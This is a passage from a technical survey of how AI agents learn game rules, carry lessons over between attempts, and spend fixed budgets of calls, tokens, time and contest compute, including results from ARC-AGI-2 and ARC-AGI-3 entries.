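| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check while a plan is running | 52.4% |

The check during a plan is the part that most directly saves interactions, and removing it hurt performance the most. Without it, 58% of the agent's moves came after a prediction in the same plan had already failed. In one LS20 level, the agent assumed it could reuse refuelling stations. The first move of a 43-move plan showed that a used station disappears, but the agent played the other 42 moves anyway and ran out of energy.

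The sizes of these effects are less certain than they appear in the table. In the main test, full Schema averaged 84.8% on the same ten games with the same model, 12 points above its score here. The limit of 2,000 moves per game can't explain the gap, because in the main test every level Opus completed in these games came within the first 956 moves. If two runs of the full system can differ by 12 points, chance could explain much of the 11 to 21 point effects.

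The paper gives no cost for these games. Fox and colleagues put the cost of the July release at $6,447, or about $258 per game, counting only the runs whose scores Schema kept. Their own log-based agent scored 94.6% with Fable 5 for $1,500, or $60 per game. Rerunning some games and keeping the better results raised the score to 97.4% and the total cost to $1,750.

On DiG-bench, where Zeng and colleagues do report costs, each completed level cost $3.40 with Schema and $4.00 with the basic harness, both using GPT-6 Astra. Schema spent more on early levels, when it was writing the program, and less on levels 9 to 14, when it could reuse the program. At medium effort, Schema won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public games over three runs, compared with 8.7 for the basic harness. At maximum effort, Schema won 20.3 and the basic harness won 18.0, so the program helped more when the model did less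 thinking of its own.

### Whether the agent needs to be told to write a program

Rodionov tested this more directly, with four versions of one coding agent. The first had to keep a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program encoding its rules, and the third received regular prompts to simplify that program. The fourth had to make the program reproduce every recorded frame exactly, and had tools for checking this. All four could run Python, so even the first could write scripts.

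| Model and effort | Text | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring a program without checking it made three of the four results worse. The checked version always scored highest, but at GPT-5.5's higher setting it beat plain text by only 2.3 points, and it used far more resources. Changing the model and effort made a much larger difference, with the text version gaining 38 points from the top row to the bottom. Each game had only one run per setting, so the small gaps may be due to chance.

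With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed every public level in 41% fewer moves than people took. A strong enough model can apparently decide when code is worth writing. The checked version still scored higher, and it also completed every level at a lower effort setting. Checking therefore seems more valuable than the program, and most valuable when the model or its thinking budget is limited.

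ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* is consistent with this, though its scores are self-reported and come from different models. TELL, which collects confirmed knowledge in a notes file, scored 43.9% on the public games for $1,406. Retrodict, which requires every proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent makes more moves, scored 99.9% for $654. But DreamTeam, whose six agents share a program of the rules, scored only 38.1% and cost $18,000.

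The leaderboard lists Rodionov's agent at 99.0% for $400. That price may be too low for a buyer paying by the token. Rodionov ran the experiments on subscription accounts, and in early tests, paying by the token cost about five times as much as the token counts implied because far less of the input came from the cache. These agents are also slow, taking almost four and a half hours on a typical game and 53 hours on the longest.

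### Revising the prompt between attempts

An agent that can try a task more than once can also improve its instructions between attempts. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) does this for a whole category of tasks. It runs the current prompt on a few examples, then a model reads the transcripts and written feedback on what went wrong and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on those examples, GEPA tests it on a larger set. GEPA keeps any prompt that is the best on at least one example, so later revisions can build on a prompt with one unusual strength.

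GEPA was compared with reinforcement learning by GRPO, which used 24,000 attempts per task. On four tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model, GEPA reached its best prompts in 678 to 6,858 attempts, 3.5 to 35 times fewer than GRPO, and scored about 3 to 19 points higher. Written feedback explains much of this advantage, as it did when Hübotter and colleagues trained a model's weights on error messages.

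Even so, 678 attempts are too many if each one involves a customer. GEPA also needs a set of similar examples to practise on, which an agent in an unfamiliar game doesn't have.

*EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), whose ideas Arjmandi built on, works on one game at a time. The agent plays a text adventure from beginning to end. A second model then reads the transcript, rewrites the prompt, records moves that worked, and adjusts the agent's settings and tools for the next attempt. EvoTest won two games that could not be won by any of the comparison methods, some of which trained the weights. But each revision requires a complete playthrough, and the environment has to allow restarts.

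Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that revises its prompt, memory and skills during play, without restarting. According to ARC Prize's leaderboard, it scored 20.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games for $774. That score is far below those of the agents that tested their rules against a record.

### How carried-over lessons fail

A false entry does more harm the longer it stays, because the agent uses it to interpret new evidence. Replaying the record catches entries that contradict something the agent has seen. In one run of the game AR25 without replay, the agent changed a rule to explain a problem on level 3. The new rule mispredicted 15 of 16 recorded moves on level 1, all of which the old rule had predicted correctly, and the agent had no tool for detecting this. But replay can't catch a rule that is wrong only in situations the agent hasn't met, so an agent still needs to test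 its rules when it reaches a new level.

Notes can also grow long. In MazeBench, an exploration game with 256 connected rooms and 100 gems to collect, Schema's program had 2,012 lines after about 20,000 moves, while a version of the agent that recorded its knowledge in prose had 6,133 lines of notes. A program can be shorter because one general rule can replace many separate observations. Managing notes also takes tool calls. In Fox and colleagues' tests, the agent without a log used 59% of its tool calls to write and find its own files, compared with 19% for the agent with a log.

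A lesson can also be true but too narrow. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games from two models that scored below 0.5% on the semi-private set. According to Rodionov's summary, the models sometimes noticed what an action did without working out the general rule, or wrongly assumed that a game worked like one they knew. They also completed early levels without learning anything that helped on later ones.

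A more general rule can stay useful for a long time. In MazeBench, Schema learned that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it or the ice ends. Almost 25,000 moves and at least 35 compactions later, it entered a new ice maze and added the room's layout to its program. It then found a 38-move route to a gem, and every move went as predicted.

An agent that improves with practice may be remembering one particular environment rather than learning something it can use elsewhere. Fox and colleagues had agents play five games of NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent, and let them keep their files between games. With GPT-5.6, agents with a full log averaged 24.5% on a scale of progress in their best of the five games, compared with 13.5% for agents without one. The difference was small in the first game, when agents had no earlier games to remember. But all five games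 used the same dungeon, so an agent could improve by remembering where the stairs and monsters were. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to a new dungeon.

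## How can an agent spend a fixed budget well?

However well an agent keeps what it has learned, it still has to choose its next step and decide when to stop. Its rule for making these choices is called its policy. With limits on tool calls, tokens and time, the best policy solves this problem:

maximise the probability of success, subject to calls ≤ B₁, tokens ≤ B₂ and time ≤ B₃

Liu, Wang and colleagues use a version of this in their study of search agents, with a separate limit for each tool. Their limits apply to each question separately, so calls left over from an easy question can't go to a hard one. Suppose 80 of 100 questions need 10 calls each and the other 20 need 150 each, for a total of 3,800 calls. A limit of 50 calls per question permits 5,000 in total but still leaves the 20 hard questions unsolved.

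### When to stop

An agent should take another step as long as

Δp × V > c

Here, Δp is the expected increase in the chance of success, V is the value of a solved task, and c is the cost of the step. Suppose a solved task is worth $20 and every ten turns cost $1.

| Turns so far | Chance of success | Value added by the last ten turns | Expected value minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | $6.00 | $5.00 |
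| 20 | 45% | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| 30 | 53% | $1.60 | $7.60 |
| 40 | 57% | $0.80 | $7.40 |
| 50 | 59% | $0.40 | $6.80 |

The agent should stop after 30 turns, because the next ten would cost $1 and add only 80 cents of value. If the task were worth $40, those ten turns would add $1.60, and the agent should stop after 40 turns.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. Reading a manual may not solve a task, but it can make the next step work. Suppose completing the task is worth $20, and the two steps together cost $2 and raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points. Together they add $8 in expected value, although the first step alone adds nothing. The agent should compare the cost of the whole plan with its expected gain.

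Under a hard limit, an agent also has to consider what else it could do with the budget each step uses. If it has three searches left, using one means giving up whatever else it could have found with that search. When the budget is tight, the agent should choose the steps that add the most per unit of budget.

### Why agents estimate the gain badly

An agent can fairly easily predict how much of the budget a step will use, but to estimate Δp it must forecast its own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested on 1,140 short Python tasks also overestimated its success rate before starting, although the test covered only models answering without extended reasoning.

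Overconfidence can make an agent stop too early. If it puts its chance of success on the $20 task at 77% when the true chance is 22%, further work appears to add at most $4.60 (23% of $20) instead of $15.60 (78%). Before the agent starts, the same error makes hopeless tasks look worth attempting.

Confidence is also a weak sign of how a particular attempt is going. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small untrained agents on the household text game ALFWorld, measuring the probability that an agent is more confident in a successful attempt than in a failed attempt at the same task, where 0.5 is chance. In the first few steps, the agents scored 0.61 and 0.46. Over all steps, both scored about 0.65, but counting the steps taken so far gave 0.75 and 0.68, probably because failed attempts tend to run longer. The agents were better at telling easy tasks from hard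 ones.

The quality of the estimate depends on how the harness prompts the agent for it. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates by telling the agent to look for bugs in the solution. Estimates made before the work began also tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though not always by a significant margin.

Agents also misjudge how much more budget they will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five frontier agents to predict this at each step, as a range, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between ability and budget awareness was only about 0.35, so stronger agents were not reliably better at this.

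### What happens when an agent may make more tool calls

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. They limited both searches and page visits. They used the earlier run-cost formula to combine token and tool costs, with no verifier and a price of 0.1 cents per tool call.

| Limit per tool | Budget shown? | Correct | Searches used | Pages read | Cost per question |
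|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

Raising the tool-call limit from 30 to 100 hardly changed how much the agent searched. It stopped when it had a plausible answer or got stuck, however much budget remained. When the harness showed the remaining budget after every tool call, the agent did as well with a limit of 10 as it had with a limit of 100 and no budget display, at about two thirds of the cost. With the display and a limit of 100, accuracy rose to 14.6%.

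The agent also got instructions on how to use the numbers. They recommended three to five different searches at once when at least 70% of the budget was left, and one precise search and at most one page when 10 to 30% was left. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the count and how much from the advice.

Tool fees made up only about 1.6 of the 9.9 cents. OpenAI and Anthropic charge one cent per search. At that price, the same searches would cost 14 cents, more than all the tokens, and saving searches would matter much more.

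While the search agent stopped too early, programming agents tended to run out of calls. On 500 software repairs with a limit of 50 calls, Gemini 3 Flash used 46 on average and solved 36.8%, so many runs were probably cut off before they finished. Showing the agent its remaining budget raised this to 55.4% with no more calls. Raising the limit to 70 without showing the remaining budget gave 63.0%, and doing both gave 70.0%.

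A larger system, BATS, adds a plan and a check of each proposed answer. After the check, the agent can accept the answer, continue, or start again with a summary of what went wrong. With a limit of 100, BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the plain agent, but it used 87 searches and cost about $1.10 per question. BATS costs about a dollar more per question than the plain agent and raises accuracy by 12 points, so the extra spending is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than about $8.30.

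BATS reached 24.6% when it kept working after its own check had approved an answer, but 18.7% when it stopped at the first approved answer. An agent's own approval is therefore a poor signal to stop, though stopping there saves money. On a set of Chinese questions, BATS with early stopping reached 37% for about 23 cents per question, while a vote among independent attempts needed more than 50 cents.

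### Choosing each step by its value

Showing the budget leaves the decision to the model. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, have a fixed program choose each step instead. The agent can search, break the question into parts, or answer. The program scores each option roughly as

score = max(0, progress + structure − scarcity) / cost

Each possible step gets a score based on progress, structure and scarcity. Progress estimates how much the step would help. Structure reflects signs such as a missing link in the evidence or a search that is repeating itself. Scarcity penalizes searching and breaking up the question when little budget remains. Fixed rules then adjust the scores, for example to prevent premature answers, and the agent takes the step with the highest score.

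Suppose searching has a combined value of 0.7 and a cost of 2, and answering has a value of 0.15 and a cost of 0.5. Each action's score is its value divided by its cost. With plenty of budget, searching scores 0.35 and answering scores 0.3, so the agent searches. If a shortage of budget later lowers the value of searching by 0.3, its score falls to 0.2 and the agent answers.

A second program selects the final answer by comparing the answer from the search with a revised version. It accepts the revision only for low-risk corrections, such as changing a yes to a no when the evidence clearly supports it. This step requires no extra model calls.

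Fang and colleagues used four very small budgets, ranging from one tool call and 100 written tokens to three calls and 500 tokens. Any answer that exceeded either limit counted as wrong. With Qwen3-32B on four sets of questions, their controller beat BATS in 10 of 16 combinations of question set and budget. It beat the tree search from *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), which divides a budget among competing lines of reasoning, in 15. With a larger model, BATS or the tree search was often better at the higher budgets.

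A larger budget sometimes made the answers worse. On one set of questions, the score for overlap with the correct answer was 0.46 at the lowest budget, 0.60 with two calls and 300 tokens, and 0.56 with three calls and 500 tokens. Fang and colleagues attribute such drops to redundant searches and badly chosen final answers. Controlling the final answer had raised all three scores by 0.02 to 0.05.

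The size of the controller's overall advantage is uncertain. In one test, the controller averaged 0.52 across the four sets and the tree search about 0.41. Removing any single part of the score lowered the controller's average to between 0.38 and 0.41, and removing scarcity lowered it most. It would be surprising if every part were separately responsible for nearly the whole gain. This test also implies improvements of 15 to 40% over the tree search, but another comparison in the same paper gives 6 to 18%.

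### When the limit is time

A time limit makes the speed of the tools important. If the model takes g seconds per turn and the tool takes s, the number of turns in T seconds is about

T / (g + s)

Suppose a small model takes 2 seconds per turn, a large one takes 8, and both have ten minutes. If tool calls are instant, the small model gets 300 turns and the large one 75. If each tool call takes 50 seconds, the small model gets 11 turns and the large one 10, so the small model's speed hardly helps.

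*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in four text adventures, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the same hardware. In the game Detective, with no tool delay and 50 to 120 seconds to play, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. With delays of about 50 seconds, the largest model did best in all four games. Models with 4 billion parameters or fewer lagged behind at every delay, despite their speed.

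Slow tools also favour thinking longer before each call, as in the earlier comparison of a careful agent with a quick one.

Most models didn't adjust to a deadline by themselves. Ma and colleagues gave each model 75% of the time it had previously taken on the same problem, and a tool for checking the clock. Qwen3-8B finished 48% of the problems in a standard mathematics set within the limit. After training with time limits, it finished 56%, and its accuracy rose from 42% to 52%. Because each limit was based on the model's own earlier time, the test measures how well a model adapts to a deadline, not which model achieves the most in a given number of seconds.

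### More steps or longer reasoning

An agent can use its time and tokens to reason longer or to take more steps. In the web experiment described earlier, Shen and colleagues improved an agent's results more by asking it to check its work in the environment than by making it think longer at each step. The agent changed its action about 25% of the time when told to check again, compared with 15% when told to think more. But repeated checks could turn right answers into wrong ones, and accuracy fell on map tasks.

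Shen and colleagues then trained a 12-billion-parameter model to use more steps by having it imitate its own successful attempts. They compared two fixed step limits with one that rose from 10 to 30 during training.

| Training | WebVoyager, 427 tasks | WebArena, 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

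Training with a 30-step limit from the start made the agent worse on WebVoyager. A long successful attempt can include many useless clicks, and the agent learns to imitate those too. Starting with short attempts taught it the basic skills. As the limit rose, the agent went back and searched again more often, and wrote less reasoning per step.

The trained agent still had trouble judging its own work. In one task it needed a code repository from 2022, noted that the one it had found was from 2021, and submitted it anyway. It also tended to return to the search engine after an error when it could have fixed the problem on the current page.

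Reasoning replaces steps only when the agent already has the information it needs. An agent looking for a recipe with enough good reviews has to open more pages to get that information, so these results are compatible with GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3, where more reasoning lowered the total cost.

### Training with 50 turns and testing with 100

An agent may also be able to use more steps than it had in training. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, tested this on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out tasks in nine simulated everyday apps. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with at most 50 turns and a context of 32,000 tokens, then tested it with 100 turns and 61,000 tokens, averaging each score over four runs.

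| Model | Turns in the test | Normal tasks | Challenge tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50 | 22.8% | – |
| Untrained | 100 | 32.4% | 19.7% |
| Trained | 50 | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| Trained | 100 | 83.2% | 66.1% |

The larger budget helped the trained model most on the hardest tasks and on apps it had not used in training. It helped the untrained model more on normal tasks, but that model still did far worse than the trained one did with half the turns. Pu and colleagues raised the turn limit and the context together, so it's unclear which mattered more. On software repairs, a similar increase raised the success rate only from 47.9% to 50.2%.

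Training with a 50-turn limit took about 259,000 attempts (90 rounds of 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks). This method also learns from failed attempts, which may be why a fixed long limit worked here but not for Shen and colleagues.

### When extra steps helped

Extra turns helped most when the old limit had cut off agents that were still making progress. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that programming agents improved greatly as the limit rose from 25 to 150 turns, but gained little after about 125. *SWE-Lego* (2026) found a similar plateau at about 140 turns. Success was most common in runs of medium length, because very short runs had explored too little and very long ones were usually stuck.

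Forcing an agent to continue after it has finished is riskier. When Li and colleagues did this, agents answered some questions correctly with a small budget but incorrectly with a larger one. The growing record interfered with the earlier reasoning, although some of the change was due to chance because each budget was a separate run.

How much extra time helps also depends on the task. In Ma and colleagues' text adventures, more time clearly raised the score because the agent had more places to explore. When the task was to train a machine-learning model, the first few versions of the code largely determined the result, and more time made little difference.

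### Controls set from outside

A cap on calls, tokens or time is the simplest control, and the harness can enforce it exactly. But a cap can stop a run that is nearly finished and waste its work, as happened with the programming agents limited to 50 calls. It also can't make an agent use its budget well. The search agent, for example, was allowed 100 searches but stopped after 14.

Another way to control spending is routing, which tries a cheap model first and an expensive one only if the cheap one fails. Fang and colleagues mention FrugalGPT and EcoAssistant as examples. At the prices used earlier, a 100-turn run costs $2.03 on GPT-6.2 Sol and $8.11 on GPT-6.2 Astra. If Sol solves 40% of tasks and a free, perfect check identifies the failures, trying Sol first costs an average of $6.90 per task instead of $8.11. At 20%, the average is $8.52, so going straight to Astra is cheaper. The break-even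 point is 25%. Routing fails when the check accepts wrong answers, and a failed first attempt may leave behind changes that the second agent has to undo.

Early stopping ends runs that look likely to fail. Lin and colleagues found that it saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. But it can also end runs that would have succeeded. Suppose 100 runs cost $2 each and 40 would succeed. A rule stops all 60 failing runs halfway, along with 4 that would have succeeded. The total cost falls from $200 to $136, and the cost per success from $5.00 to $3.78. But if each success is worth $20, the 4 lost successes cost $80, more than the $64 saved.

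A harness can also divide a large budget among several fresh sessions. Liu, Mang and colleagues look for the point at which continuing a session begins to improve results more slowly than starting new ones. On one packing problem, this came at 38 million tokens, so with a budget of 100 million their rule recommended

100 / 38, rounded down = 3 sessions

Three sessions were rated higher than one long session or ten short ones, by margins that correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons, respectively. To apply the rule, someone first has to find the turning point by running long sessions on the same task, because the average for similar tasks did not predict it. This makes the rule useful for work that comes up repeatedly, but hard to apply to a problem that needs solving only once.

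### Awareness learned in training

Training can make an agent adapt its work to the budget from the start. The model Ma and colleagues trained reasoned longer when it had more time, while the original Qwen models hardly changed how long they reasoned. Lin and colleagues found that training improved agents' alerts and early stopping.

What a model learns depends on the reward. Ma and colleagues gave a bonus for correct answers on time that grew with the share of the time used:

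bonus = λ × sin(π/2 × time used / time limit)

The constant λ sets the size of the bonus. An answer at half the time limit gets 71% of the full bonus, and one at 90% gets 99%. This teaches the model to use the time it has, even when an earlier answer would be just as good. To learn the stopping rule, a model would need a reward that subtracts a penalty for the time used.

Finishing on time also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, training raised the share finished on time from 30% to 53%, but accuracy rose only from 27% to 33%. Imitating examples that met a deadline was enough to raise the on-time share to 47%. Further reinforcement learning without a time limit reduced that share to 33%, so later training can undo the improvement in timing.

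Learned budget awareness usually requires access to the model's weights, as do the policies that decide when to train. This awareness also can't guarantee that an agent stays within its budget. Even after training, Ma and colleagues' model missed the deadline on 44 to 48% of problems when it had 75% of its usual time. The harness still has to enforce the limit, and it should prompt the agent for its best answer so far before the budget runs out.

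## What works when the computing is capped in advance?

The ARC Prize contests give every entrant the same computing budget. Each team submits a program that attempts tasks the team has never seen, running on a standard computer without internet access. One contest uses the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and the other uses the games of ARC-AGI-3.

### Twelve hours on four graphics cards

Programs entered in the ARC-AGI-2 competition run for at most twelve hours on four NVIDIA L4 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives these limits for a 2025 entry, and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) gives the same limits for 2026. A run covers 240 hidden puzzles, which allows an average of 12 minutes on one card for each. The program can submit two answers for every test grid. Prizewinners must also publish their code, according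 to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the cost of the best 2025 entry at $0.20 per task. That is $48 for the whole run, or $1 per hour for each card. A full run in 2026 costs about the same if rental prices haven't changed.

Nguyen and Trinh generated about 490 tokens per second on this computer with Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model with 27 billion parameters. That rate gives 21 million tokens in twelve hours, or about 62,000 for each of roughly 340 test grids. Generating 21 million output tokens with GPT-6.2 Sol would cost $210.

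The limit applies to the whole run, so time left over from easy puzzles can go to hard ones. If half the grids need only 20,000 tokens each, the other half can use about 104,000 each. The search agents described earlier had a separate limit for every question, so they couldn't do this.

### From 24% to 91%

The best score on the private puzzles was 24.03% in 2025. In results ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25%, and four teams passed the contest's 85% target. Faisal credits the progress in 2026 to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but gives no details of how Chen's system works. The 2025 winner and Nguyen and Trinh's 2026 entry, which scored 56.67% on the semi-private half of the hidden puzzles, show more clearly how a team can divide a capped budget.

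The 2025 winner was NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers. Most of its preparation went into a 4-billion-parameter model that writes answer grids directly. The team trained it beforehand on 3.26 million samples, many of them variations on artificial puzzles. During the contest run, the system did three things for each puzzle:

1. It trained a LoRA adapter on the puzzle's solved examples, much as Akyürek and colleagues had done.
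2. It searched for likely answer grids. The search builds a grid token by token and abandons it once its probability falls below a cut-off.
3. It ranked the surviving grids by how likely the model found them when the puzzle was rotated, flipped or otherwise transformed.

The cut-off limits how much computing the search needs. With a cut-off of 5%, for example, at most 20 grids can pass, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Random sampling would keep producing the same likely grids and could still miss a grid whose probability is 5%.

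NVARC took this design from the ARChitects, who used it in 2024 and came second in 2025 with a different one. The ARChitects' 2025 model starts with a grid of blanks, fills them in, and then repeatedly improves its guess.

### Making a model fit the budget

Nguyen and Trinh tried three models within the limits.

| Model | Version | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's 4B grid model | As released | 28.96% |
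| | Trained further on 1,920 real puzzles | 31.72% |
| | The same, using all four cards and a new schedule | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | First version | 26.81% |
| | Trained on its own correct solutions, with a new procedure for the run | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125B | Reduced to fit in memory, with a tool for checking programs | 56.67% |

Most of the 27-billion-parameter model's gain came from the procedure rather than the training. The system gives every grid one long attempt before any grid gets a second. After each answer, the model writes a Python program for the puzzle's rule, and the system tests it on the solved examples. A program that passes provides a second answer, which is usually right. The system also limits the model's thinking, though the answers it had to give at the limit were rarely correct.

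The result was slightly better than the 42.4% ARC Prize measured for the original model without a time limit, at $0.45 per task. A good procedure can therefore make up for a tight budget, at least for this model.

The largest model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had a different problem, a shortage of memory. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer has many small sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. It uses 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters per token, which makes it fast, but all 125 billion have to be in memory. That left room for only 550,000 tokens of working text across all attempts. Nguyen and Trinh removed 216 of the 512 experts in each layer and stored some of the remaining data more compactly, which made room for 1.96 million tokens. If each attempt takes 60,000 tokens, the computer can work on 32 attempts at once instead of 9.

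Accuracy fell when the experts to keep were chosen by how often the model used them on puzzles, without regard to how much each contributed to the output.

Nguyen and Trinh also built 95,993 artificial puzzles from 12,000 rules, with automatic checks that each puzzle's examples ruled out the most similar rules. A grid model trained on both these and the real puzzles scored 28.61%, less than with the real puzzles alone. The artificial puzzles may have been too unlike the real ones, since their output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10% of cases, compared with 70% in the public evaluation puzzles.

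Better open models account for much of the 2026 gains. One team reached 33% with the 2025 winner's model and almost 57% with a newer one on the same computer. This improvement doesn't explain the further rise to Chen's 91.25%.

A system can also add a fast method to a slower one without taking much of the slower one's time. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which searches for a short program that explains a puzzle and uses no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles and can attempt all 240 hidden ones in under five minutes on the contest computer. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. That is 2.6 points above the average Nguyen and Trinh measured for NVARC's model alone, but single runs of that model vary with a standard deviation of 1.9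 points, so the gain could be luck.

### Why brute force stopped working in the games

Tufa Labs, a small research company in Zurich, won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. It had also won a preview contest in the summer of 2025 with a very different agent, StochasticGoose. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* reports that StochasticGoose completed 18 levels on three private games and scored 12.58%.

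Dries Smit built StochasticGoose in two weeks and explains it in *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), Machine Learning Street Talk's interview with the team. (Tufa Labs sponsors Machine Learning Street Talk.) The agent could make about 100,000 moves in the time allowed and had more than 4,000 to choose from at each point. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't suit the games, because the only reward comes from finishing a level, and the agent never plays that level again. Smit therefore trained a small network during play to predict which moves would change the screen. The agent tried those moves more often and avoided the rest.

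This method stopped working well after two changes to the benchmark. In the new games, an on-screen timer advances even when an action achieves nothing, so every action changes the screen and the network has nothing useful to learn from. ARC Prize also began to score agents with RHAE, whose squared penalty gives a score near zero to an agent that takes a hundred times as many actions as a person.

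The team switched to a language model, which is much slower per move but wastes fewer moves. ARC Prize's report on its June milestone prize describes that version, called The Duck, though the final system may differ. It runs Qwen 3.6 27B on the contest computer and works in a live Python session:

1. The harness puts the state of the game into Python variables. The model can view the board as an image or as text, or zoom in on one part of it.
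2. The model reasons about the game and writes code to examine the board or plan a route.
3. The code makes a move, and the model sees the result.

Writing code saves computation as well as moves. Smit points out that a model choosing each move separately uses as much computation on the tenth step down a straight corridor as on deciding where to go. A program can take all ten steps after one decision.

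The Duck deletes its oldest messages when the context fills up, as the official harness once did. But variables in a live Python session remain after the messages that created them are deleted, so the agent can still keep what it needs.

The team found that its hand-designed tools made the model perform worse, and it credits its progress to better base models and the ability to see images. The entry that came third in June also did best with all its extra components switched off. The second-placed entry kept part of the older approach. Its fixed rules favour clicks on small, button-like shapes and prevent clicks on types of object that never respond.

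Tufa Labs' result shows that a good score no longer requires a frontier model or hundreds of dollars per game. The score is higher than the 62.7% that GPT-6 Astra reached with the standard harness, but this doesn't show that Tufa Labs' agent is the better player, because the harnesses differ and the games probably do too.

### Models that start from nothing

Some entrants avoid large models. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from random weights in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It trained on the original ARC puzzles, including the solved examples from the evaluation puzzles but not the answers it would be tested on. It also learned a separate set of numbers for each puzzle, which indicate which rule to apply. The trained model solved 44% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles at a total cost of 67 cents, or less than a fifth of a cent per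 puzzle.

This total includes all the training, because the method does not build on an earlier model. The saving depends on having many puzzles at once, because they share one training run. Someone with a single new puzzle would have to do the whole run or find a way to adapt the finished model.

| Model | Training | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | On one puzzle at a time, with no other data | 20–34% | 4% |
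| Vakde's transformer | On all the puzzles together | 44% | 7% |
| TRM, 7M parameters | On ARC puzzles, with repeated refinement of each answer | 45% | 8% |
| STRM, a simpler version of TRM | As for TRM | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| VARC, several models combined | On ARC puzzles as images, then on each new puzzle | 60.4% | – |

The CompressARC and TRM scores come from ARC Prize, STRM's from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), and VARC's from *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026). Cost varies far more than accuracy. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, Vakde says an earlier $2 model was 333 times cheaper than TRM, which implies that TRM cost about $670. The 67-cent model matches TRM on ARC-AGI-1 at about a thousandth of that cost.

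None of the models with a score on both sets got past 9% on the harder one. Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, which is surprising given those scores. NVARC's model is about 50 times larger and averaged 29% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs. Faisal doesn't say what data the small model trained on, what the training cost, or whether it trains again on each puzzle, so the result is not yet evidence for test-time training in particular.

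### What $0.20 per task leaves out

The contest limits computing only in the final run. Teams can use as much computing as they like beforehand, so *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) treats training before and during the test as separate budgets.

Preparation can take far more computing than the run. One 2025 entrant generated 2.3 million artificial puzzles for a model with 200 million parameters. Generating Nguyen and Trinh's artificial puzzles took 56 hours on 14 processors, and checking them took another 26 hours on eight. They also report 189 runs on the hidden puzzles. At $48 for a full run, those would cost about $9,100, or $38 for each of the 240 puzzles in the final test. The runs covered many versions of three systems, so only part of that money would have gone to the best one, but finding it required comparing it with others.

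This total excludes the developers' time and the original training of the Qwen models, which their maker gives away. It also excludes work inherited from earlier winners: Nguyen and Trinh, like Case and Danger, started from NVARC's published model and didn't have to pay for its training. Because winners must publish their code, reaching the same score costs entrants less each year.

Spread over 100,000 tasks instead of 240, though, the $9,100 for test runs would add only nine cents to each.

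### Using these methods under other limits

The scheduling methods are the easiest to reuse under a fixed computing budget. Any system with a set amount of computing for a batch of tasks can pool it, make one proper attempt at each task, and use what remains for second attempts. Fitting more attempts into memory also helps wherever the hardware is fixed. If the limit is in dollars, renting a different machine may be cheaper.

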